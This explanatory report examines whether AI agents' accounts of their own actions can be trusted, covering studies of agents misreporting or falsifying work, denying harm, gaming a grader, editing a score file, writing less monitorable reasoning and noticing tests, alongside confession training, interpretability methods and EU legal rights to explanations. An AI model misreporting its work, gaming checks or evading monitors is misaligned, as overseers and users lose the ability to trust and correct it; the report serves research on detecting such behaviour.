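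Agents can also deny harm that they noticed while working. In an experiment in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents unintentionally ran code that the researchers had planted. They had expressed awareness of a risk in 74% of the trials where the code ran. Only 13 final reports mentioned the security problem, and three of those denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

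The newest models may be more honest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its current flagship, gives results on coding tasks that staff chose because they were likely to make a model misreport its work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so about four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol was about ten times as likely as Astra to leave that out of its final message. Smyth and colleagues tested Sol but not Astra, so their figures may be too pessimistic for Astra.

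Questioning the agent again is a poor substitute for checking its work, even with Astra. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo also warned that the low rate is weak evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere, because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested.

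### How training could reward a false report

Developers train models to be truthful, but they also reward them for completing tasks, and the person or program grading them may see only the final message. Falsely claiming to have done a tedious job takes much less work than doing it properly. If the grader can't tell the difference, training will sometimes reinforce false claims. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for o3's false claims.

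They also consider a second explanation, in which the grader never made a mistake. If all the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, training would never have distinguished finishing the job from reporting it finished. A model that had learned to report the job finished would then look perfect until somebody gave it a hard job. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, or whether training is the cause at all.

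OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to include impossible tasks in training and reward the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but Smyth and colleagues still found that 94% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. Honesty learned on impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but long.

### The hint experiment

The woman also wants to know why the agent cancelled her policy. Here the second premise is doubtful, because the stored text doesn't include the network's calculation. When she asks for a reason, the model starts a new calculation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this second calculation draws on whatever produced the first. The model might just infer a plausible explanation from the cancellation itself, as an outsider would.

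A reasoning model's chain of thought looks more promising, because the model writes it before acting. Researchers test its faithfulness by planting a clue:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a clue added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. They count how many of those chains of thought mention the clue.

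If 50 answers change and 20 of their chains of thought mention the user's remark, the faithfulness score is 20/50, or 40%. In the other 30 cases, the model gave some other justification for an answer that the remark probably caused. A few answers would have changed by chance, so this test needs comparison runs, just as a replay does.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported on this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites that paper among studies in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe what had determined their decisions. Reasoning models still seem more faithful than their predecessors. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three of them were much more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the comparison used only clues about the user's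 opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found reasoning models generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

When an explanation doesn't mention the clue, however, the reader can't tell why. According to *What Would Falsify It?*, the calculation that produces the explanation might never use the clue, or might use it without naming it, and the text would look the same in both cases. The distinction hardly matters to the woman, who doesn't learn about the clue either way, but it matters to anyone who hopes to fix the problem by training, because a model can't learn to report something that the calculation behind its explanation never uses.

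### Harder-to-monitor reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Developers now often measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. They give the chain of thought to a second model, the monitor, and ask it what the first model did or whether a clue changed its answer. OpenAI has committed to publishing such results with its new reasoning models for as long as it relies on monitoring them.

In September 2026 the results got worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol" and that its chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information. The company adds that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. But the more detailed system card also reports lower monitorability in tests without that instruction, so the caveat doesn't explain the whole decline.

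Most of that decline comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than Sol, with more of them empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed where Astra wrote more, but it remained in two sets of tests. One set used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical rationale.

In the same health tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Someone who read only the answers would have learned more about the opinion's influence from Astra than from Sol, while someone who read only the reasoning would have learned less. This doesn't fit the common assumption that the chain of thought is a more candid account than the final answer.

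OpenAI also tested how well models can follow instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol and under 2% for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly.

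That question needed recall rather than reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires that reasoning. A chain of thought should therefore be most informative about difficult steps, where the model has to write to make progress. In the woman's case, deciding that a monthly insurance payment is a subscription was an easy step, and the model could have done it without writing anything about it. Many users also see only a summary of the chain of thought, because providers keep the full text private for commercial and security reasons.

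### Asking a model about its own activity

A model might instead be able to examine its own network and report what is happening there. Testing this requires knowing the right answer in advance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that meets this requirement, which Lindsey of Anthropic first published in 2025. While a network processes text, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculation. The researchers took a pattern of activations that corresponds to a known concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during a conversation. They had told the model that this might happen, and they asked whether it noticed anything. In control trials, they added nothing.

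Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an inserted thought and named it correctly at the start of its reply, before it could have inferred the thought from its own words. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

The two rates have very different consequences for someone who relies on the answer. Suppose the researchers insert a concept in half of all trials. When the model reports an insertion, it is almost certainly right. When it reports nothing, the chance that there was an insertion only falls from 50% to

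(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

"I don't notice anything" is thus nearly worthless as evidence, and it is the answer the model gives most of the time.

Other researchers have since found similar effects in open models, which anyone can inspect. Their results are stronger evidence that models can detect an inserted concept than that they can describe it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models and found that they could detect an insertion but tended to make up what it was. Their wrong guesses, most commonly "apple" in both models, were unrelated in meaning to the inserted concept. The original researchers similarly warned that anything a model says beyond detecting and naming the concept may be invented.

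*Latent Introspection* (2026) found almost the reverse problem in an open model called Qwen-32B. The probabilities the model assigned to possible answers shifted when there had been an insertion, so some information about the insertion had reached the output. But by default, the model's written answers denied that there had been one.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light additional training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, again without false alarms, on concepts the model had not seen in training. The model named the concept correctly 71% of the time. Reporting a pattern that researchers inserted is still much less than reporting why an insurer's email led to a cancellation, which involves only the network's normal operation.

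### A second report that earns reward only for honesty

If models misreport their work because training rewards a convincing answer, developers could ask for a second report and reward it separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such a method, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the main answer, a system message asks the model for a "confession", which must list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

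In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where a model that cheated on the task can earn a reward for reporting it and also keep the reward from cheating.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to write a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences as though it had counted the words. In the confession, it reported that the counts were wrong.

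Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI puts the probability of a false negative, defined as the model breaking an instruction and then not confessing it, at 4.4%. As OpenAI words this definition, the figure is a share of all answers, not just those in which the model misbehaved. The share of misbehaviour left unconfessed would be 5.5% if the model had misbehaved in 80% of the tests, and 22% if it had misbehaved in 20%.

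A further experiment is more persuasive than the headline number. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool to grade both the main answers and the confessions. During training, the main answers got worse while appearing to improve, but the confessions became more honest. By the end, the model confessed nearly every time it had failed to comply, apparently because admitting how it had fooled the judge was easier than finding a second way to fool it in the confession.

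OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a coherent false one that gets past the judge. A critic on LessWrong, in *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, thinks this is probably true today but won't be for long. If a model confesses to nothing, or only to something minor, checking that statement is as hard as checking the original work. Confession training therefore works best while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. This seems right, and it means we can't assume the 2025 results will hold for stronger models. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that it used relatively little computation and data.

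A more immediate limit is that almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. In the insurance case, "Tidy up my subscriptions" is ambiguous, and an agent that mistakes home insurance for a subscription will sincerely confirm that it followed the instruction. She is most likely to discover the mistake in the section on judgement calls, where a good confession might mention that the agent had counted insurance as a subscription.

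Models can also make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to get models to reveal unusual tendencies deliberately built into them. A control model with no such tendency still produced a specific and sinister "confession", with details that came largely from the wording of the question. Somebody who asks an agent "Why did you hide the insurance cancellation from me?" may therefore receive a detailed account of a motive that never existed.

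### Training a model to explain its own computation

Confessions cover whether a model followed its instructions, but not how it reached its answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* examines whether a model can learn to describe its own internal representations and mechanisms, and whether it has privileged access to them, meaning a better view than an outsider could get.

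To test whether a model has privileged access to its own workings, researchers can train it to explain itself, train a second model to explain the first, and compare the accuracy of their explanations. If the second model does just as well, self-explanation is only another kind of outside analysis, and a company might as well use a separate explainer that has no stake in the answer. Either way, researchers need independent measurements of the network to supply the correct explanations for training and to grade the results, so the method still depends on examining the network from outside.

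Several projects train honesty more directly. Anthropic compared techniques on models that generate statements they believe to be false, and got the best results from further training on general examples of not deceiving and from prompts that encourage honesty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an "honest persona" into a small set of additional weights, which the software switches off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change how the main model behaves. Confession training, by contrast, alters the weights the model uses for its ordinary work. The same paper describes a method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, after which they also admitted to hidden objectives in other tests. That is encouraging, but all of these methods improve the third premise, and none of them gives a model information it lacks about its reasons.

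### When a self-report can stand alone

False reports about work mostly overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on building and improving other agents with the records of what they had done. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the actual rate of false admissions could still be as high as about 13%, but the asymmetry makes sense, since training gives a model little reason to understate its success.

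The evidence supports the following rule:

- **An admission of failure, a gap or harm** may stand alone as a reason to stop and look. It shouldn't stand alone as proof of what went wrong, because models can invent the details.
- **A claim that work is finished, checked or harmless** needs checking against a log. So does any list that the reader will take to be complete.
- **A stated reason** is a hypothesis. A log can refute it, for instance by showing that the agent never opened the email it cites, but only a replay or an examination of the network can support it.

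An agent's admission of a gap in its work is worth acting on, even though most agents don't make one. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the agents that honestly admitted a gap in their reviews missed 77% of the planted defects, more than any other group.

The log has to come from software that the agent can't write to. Some of the transcripts METR examined were faked, and a report's agreement with a faked record is no evidence that the report is true.

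Checking an agent's report can take little work. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records, guided by a list of common kinds of error. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when they gave it the same records and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Because the checker still missed 13%, a plain count is safer for payments and cancellations. Suppose the agent tells the woman on Friday that it cancelled two streaming services and a magazine. Her software only has to count the calls to the cancellation tool in the log, and it would find four instead of three.

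## Reading the model's internal state

Counting the cancellations in the log can't show why the agent included the insurance. To find out without relying on the model's own explanation, researchers try to read its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A language model processes each token in a series of stages called layers, and each layer passes a list of thousands of numbers to the next.

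Anyone with the model's weights can recompute Tuesday's activations by running the recorded text through the same version again. The numbers will be the same apart from small rounding differences, so the company doesn't need to have saved them. This is easier than replaying the task, because the model writes nothing new and nobody has to simulate the insurer.

### Probes

A probe is a simple detector for one property. To find out whether the model represents home insurance as a subscription, an engineer could build one as follows:

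1. Collect a few hundred texts about subscriptions and a few hundred about other regular bills.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations *h* at one layer.
3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w* · *h* + *b* positive for subscriptions and negative for other bills.
4. Test the score on texts that played no part in step 3.
5. Apply it to Tuesday's activations at the words "home insurance".

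The probe outputs a single number. Good results in step 4 show that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use it. The engineer can test whether it does by changing the activations to lower the score. If the insurance then no longer appears on the to-do list, the property the probe measures probably contributed to the cancellation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) shows why such a detector can be better than asking the model. The researchers studied a model that colleagues at Anthropic had trained to exploit an automatic grader's flaws and keep quiet about it. One pattern of activity related to those flaws appeared in all 100 short chats tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. The model tended to add an extra verse about the task to its poems, which the flawed grader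 supposedly favored. When the researchers suppressed this pattern and similar ones, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

However, an engineer has to suspect something before building a probe for it. An engineer who never thought of the word "subscription" would need a method that starts from the output and works backwards.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model got from one prompt to one token of its output. A single neuron usually does several unrelated jobs, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute that is easier to interpret for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model then available to customers. The substitute has 30 million features, and many of them each become active for a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, software calculates how strongly each active feature contributes to the others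 and to the output, then removes the weak links. People label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them.

For example, the model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Since the graph describes the substitute model, it is only a hypothesis about the real one. The researchers tested it by replacing the Texas features with California ones inside the real model, which then answered "Sacramento".

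The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

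The model added correctly but wrongly explained how it had done so, and no log could have revealed the error. Replaying the sum with different numbers would have shown that the answer depended on each number, which is true of both the method the model described and the one it used. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

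In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested the result was 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. According to the graph, it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved its answer away from 0.8. The hint experiments in the previous section can show that a user's suggestion changed an answer, while this graph also shows how the model used the suggestion.

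### Decoders

Attribution graphs take an expert to read, whereas decoders are language models that translate activations into ordinary sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains decoders to take a set of activations and an open-ended question, such as "What is the user asking for?", and write an answer.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a typical decoder, which is a copy of the inspected model with a small set of extra weights. It receives activations from one layer at the last ten tokens of a prompt. It is trained on about a million constructed examples, including questions about hidden instructions and about the words near the recorded tokens. In an earlier version called LatentQA, another language model writes the instructions, questions and correct answers, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

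Researchers can check such a decoder on questions whose answers they know. But nobody has a set of correct answers to "Why did you cancel the insurance?", so they have to hope that skill at recovering instructions carries over to reasons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call this a core limitation of decoders trained on known answers. Their own method needs none, apart from a warm-up on summaries of text. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, which they score as

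1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means a perfect match. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so they missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. A good score doesn't prove that each sentence in the description is true. The systems describe activations but don't answer questions, so the reader has to search their descriptions for anything relevant.

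The decoder's accuracy depends heavily on the task. On a set of classification questions with known answers, the accuracy of the version for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% after the warm-up to 86% after full training. In a harder test, an automated auditor had to find the hidden goal of the model trained to exploit a grader. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the decoder succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

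In one of the study's cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. Someone comparing the report with the log could see that the report was false but not why, and might suspect a deliberate lie.

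The decoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers think it registered the mismatch rather than planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported the idea that the model relied on its earlier calculation, since features from that calculation for a number ending in 91 outweighed those for the tool's 92. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using a decoder to suggest explanations and then testing them with other methods.

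### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a method in July 2026 that produces single words. It looks for activations that would make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations *h* would change the final layer's activations, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers *J*, known as the average Jacobian, and they call the method the Jacobian lens. In simplified form,

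word scores = *U*(*Jh*),

where *U* is the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. The output is a ranked list, and the top entries are the words the model is most ready to say. An engineer can also track the score of one word, which gives a probe that needs no labelled examples.

The researchers checked that these words affect what the model does. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

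In a larger test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split each concept's representation into the part the lens can express, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the first part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally strong swap of the rest. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the paper's findings on an open model.

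The lens has already helped check an agent's conduct. In a pre-release test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as the model typed the false values.

However, a model does a lot without using these words. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. If the woman's agent classed insurance as a subscription just as automatically, the word "subscription" might never have appeared in the lens. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, so it could show "subscription" next to "insurance"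 without showing how the model related them.

### Invented and missing evidence

Decoders have some of the same faults as self-reports. One decoder claimed that a text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. A reader can catch these errors by checking the original text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasons that way.

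The researchers reply that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. This helps, but they established both patterns only for claims about the text. They used indirect checks for claims about what the model privately recognised. For example, they expected a model to be more likely to recognise a test when it was in one. The decoder's descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in a well-known coding test and in less than 1% of real conversations, although Claude almost never mentioned it.

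A decoder can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the decoder being able to put it into words. So if a decoder doesn't mention the insurer's email, that is poor evidence that the email played no part.

Attribution graphs are incomplete too. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Their graphs include uninterpretable "error nodes" for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The graphs also take as given which earlier words the model drew on at each point. A graph of the to-do list might therefore show that the words "monthly plan" contributed to the cancellation, but not why the model paid attention to them.

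A researcher can test a positive finding in the real model. If suppressing the "monthly plan" features removes the insurance from the list, those features mattered, even if the graph missed other things. No similar test can confirm a negative finding, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit.

Omissions are even harder to explain. The woman may well ask, "Why didn't you check with me first?", but a graph traces only what was active. In one experiment, the researchers disguised a request for dangerous instructions, and the model began to comply before it refused. The graph couldn't show why the model hadn't refused at once, so they compared it with a graph of an immediate refusal, guessed which connection was missing and artificially activated the relevant feature. This could make the model refuse immediately. To answer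 the woman's question, an engineer would similarly need a case in which the agent did ask for confirmation.

### When analysts reach different conclusions

An explanation from inside the network may also depend on how the analyst set up the software. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale searched for the circuit, the set of connections that produces this behaviour, while varying seven choices that a competent analyst might make. Every option came from published software.

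Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under the EU's AI Act. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers. The second most common (28.5%) contradicted it by attributing the behaviour to the late layers.

The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements. To calculate it, one squares each statement's share, adds the squares and subtracts the total from 1:

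1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + …) = 0.732.

This is the source of the 73.2% that Mahale cites in the later study of agents as the rate at which a "filed" claim flips. No provider had filed any of these statements, and the figure is much lower under stricter comparisons.

| What the compared analyses have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Only the model and the task | 73.2% |
| The same measure of a circuit's quality | 59.4% |
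| The same circuit size | 27.5% |
| The same circuit size, with statements that name only the layers | 27.1% |

Much of the overall disagreement therefore comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. But 27% probably understates the disagreement, because the largest circuits all produced the same statement, which lowers the average. For circuits of up to 2,000 connections, the rate ranged from 34% to 58%, depending on size. Mahale also wrote statements for people affected by a decision. Even in the simplest version, which had only two possible statements, the statement flipped in 39.5% of pairs, compared with 50% if it were chosen at random.

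The study tested one model on one task, using a different technique from Anthropic's attribution graphs, so nobody knows whether its figures apply to a modern agent. Circuits found by analysis were more consistent than random circuits of the same size, which had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the study doesn't show that circuits are worthless.

Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a claim should list the defensible settings in advance and report how many lead to the same statement. The loosest threshold in the study is 80% agreement, but the most common statement reached only 41.1%. Without this disclosure, the company in the insurance case could respond to a complaint by trying many settings and sending the woman the most convenient explanation.

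### Who could do this for a user

All these methods need access to the activations, which in practice means access to the weights. A customer of a closed model receives only its output, so she can't use these methods. The provider can, and so can an outside expert if the provider gives them access. If the agent is built on an open model, its operator or any capable engineer could use them.

Anthropic used its decoder in the pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It has published code for the decoder and the Jacobian lens, and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia hosts demonstrations of both on open models. Neither announcement offers Claude's users readings of the model's internal state during their own conversations, and as of November 2026 no other large provider of closed models seemed to offer them.

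If a provider agreed to examine the woman's case, an engineer could start by running a decoder on the few tokens in entry 3 of the log where the model added "home insurance" to the to-do list, and then test whatever explanation it suggested. The provider wouldn't have to decode the whole task, which would take a lot of computation because Anthropic's decoder writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads. Since the provider has an interest in the result, the woman would have good reason to want an independent expert to choose the settings.

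## Rights to an account in current law

So far, the woman has depended on what the company chooses to give her. Several laws already entitle people to information about automated systems, but lawmakers wrote most of them for people subject to an organisation's decision, such as a borrower refused a loan. The woman's agent, however, was acting for her. Much older law requires those who act for others to give a fuller account, but it binds only people and organisations.

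| Right | Who holds it | Against whom | What they must provide | Deadline | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: access to personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | Anyone whose data an organisation processes | The controller | A copy of the data, and their purposes and recipients | One month, or three for complex requests | First copy free |
| EU: explanation of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | The person the decision concerns | The controller | The procedure and principles behind the result | As above | Free |
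| EU: explanation of a decision that used high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 86) | The person the decision harms | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | None stated |
| EU: data from connected products (Data Act) | The product's user | The data holder, often the manufacturer | The data that use of the product generates | Without undue delay | Free |
| California: automated decision rules, from January 2027 | A consumer who is the subject of a significant decision | The business that made it | Purpose, logic and outcome | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | Free |
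| South Korea: AI Basic Act | A person whom AI significantly affects | The AI business | Main criteria and principles, as far as feasible | None stated | None stated |
| Agency law | The principal | A human or corporate agent | Money and property handled, and important facts | Depends on the law and the contract | Depends on the contract |

### A copy of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For Tuesday's task, that is probably the company that runs the agent. If the company rents its model from a provider, the provider may be processing data only on the company's behalf, and the woman would have to ask the company.

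Under Article 12, the controller must answer without undue delay and within a month at the latest. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the requester about the extension within the first month. It can charge for further copies. It can also refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it must be able to prove that the request is either of these.

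Under EU law, a person who requests a copy of her personal data doesn't need to give a reason. In a 2023 case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient could have a free first copy of his dental records even if he wanted it for a possible claim against his dentist. Two other rulings that year made the right more useful for obtaining logs. In one, the Court held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, which can require extracts from documents or databases where the person needs the context. In the other, it held that a customer of a Finnish bank could find out when and why the bank's staff had consulted his data, though not normally which employees had consulted it.

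Her right of access therefore seems to cover most of Tuesday's log. Entry 7, for instance, identifies her policy and records what happened to it. The right should also cover the agent's stored memory of her, including anything the summary on her screen leaves out, because an inference about a person is still personal data. Her claim to the operator's standing instructions is weaker, since they are presumably the same for every customer. The company could object to disclosing the model version on similar grounds.

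The right covers only data that the controller has. It doesn't require the controller to create a log, and the GDPR bars controllers from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the GDPR's right of access. Under the proposal, controllers could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might say this of someone gathering evidence for a claim. The Commission put this change in one of two bills. The other, on AI, became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery but leaves the GDPR's access rules unchanged. There is no confirmation that the bill narrowing the right has passed, so it is worth checking the current text of Article 12 before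 making a request.

### The refused phone contract

The GDPR also entitles people to reasons for some decisions. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a decision about them solely by automated processing and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

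A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more.

In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the agency, which had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". That wasn't enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The agency provided nothing further. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, and CK had to sue again.

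The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The court had good reason to want a check, because CK had been told that her credit was very good but had actually been assessed as unable to afford €10 a month.

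The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency can't use the complexity of the process as an excuse. If the actual result differed from the one it reported to her, the agency must explain how it reached the actual result. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

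The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Engineers test the same kind of claim about an agent by replaying its run with one change.

By this standard, a company that sends the woman its raw log hasn't explained anything, although she may be entitled to the log as well. The word "actually" also rules out a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

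The judgment gives CK less help in checking whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check this. The Court of Justice answered that she can check her personal data through the ordinary right to a copy, but it didn't adopt the expert's list or require the comparison scores. She could therefore receive a clear explanation and still be unable to tell whether it was false, the problem that prompted the Vienna court's question.

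The expert assumed that CK's score came from a formula that somebody at the agency could read. A company that used a neural network, such as a language model, to make the decision has the same duty but no reliable way to find out which principles the network applied. The Court didn't consider what a controller should do in that situation. The controller's best option would probably be to replay the decision with different data.

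### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exclusion of this kind. It set out a procedure instead:

1. The controller identifies the information that it believes to be a trade secret or somebody else's personal data.
2. It gives that information to the data protection authority or the court.
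3. The authority or court weighs the interests of both sides in the particular case.
4. It decides how much the person may see.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also repeated the principle that weighing these interests should not leave the person with no information.

This procedure could make explanations more accurate as well as protect secrets, because an official who sees the real formula may notice that the company's explanation doesn't match it. But the Court required the official only to decide what the person may see, not to check the explanation against the formula.

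Getting an account can also take a long time. The Court gave its judgment more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Article 12's one-month deadline does little to help someone facing a company willing to litigate over a €10 contract.

Companies can't easily avoid these duties by splitting a decision between two firms. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. But if a bank employee really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision probably isn't automated in the GDPR's sense, and the applicant needs another basis for demanding an explanation.

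### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person demand an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The text after the July 2026 amendments, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, contains no deadline or rule about fees.

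The right applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The law firm Steptoe notes that the right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and electricity supply. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR.

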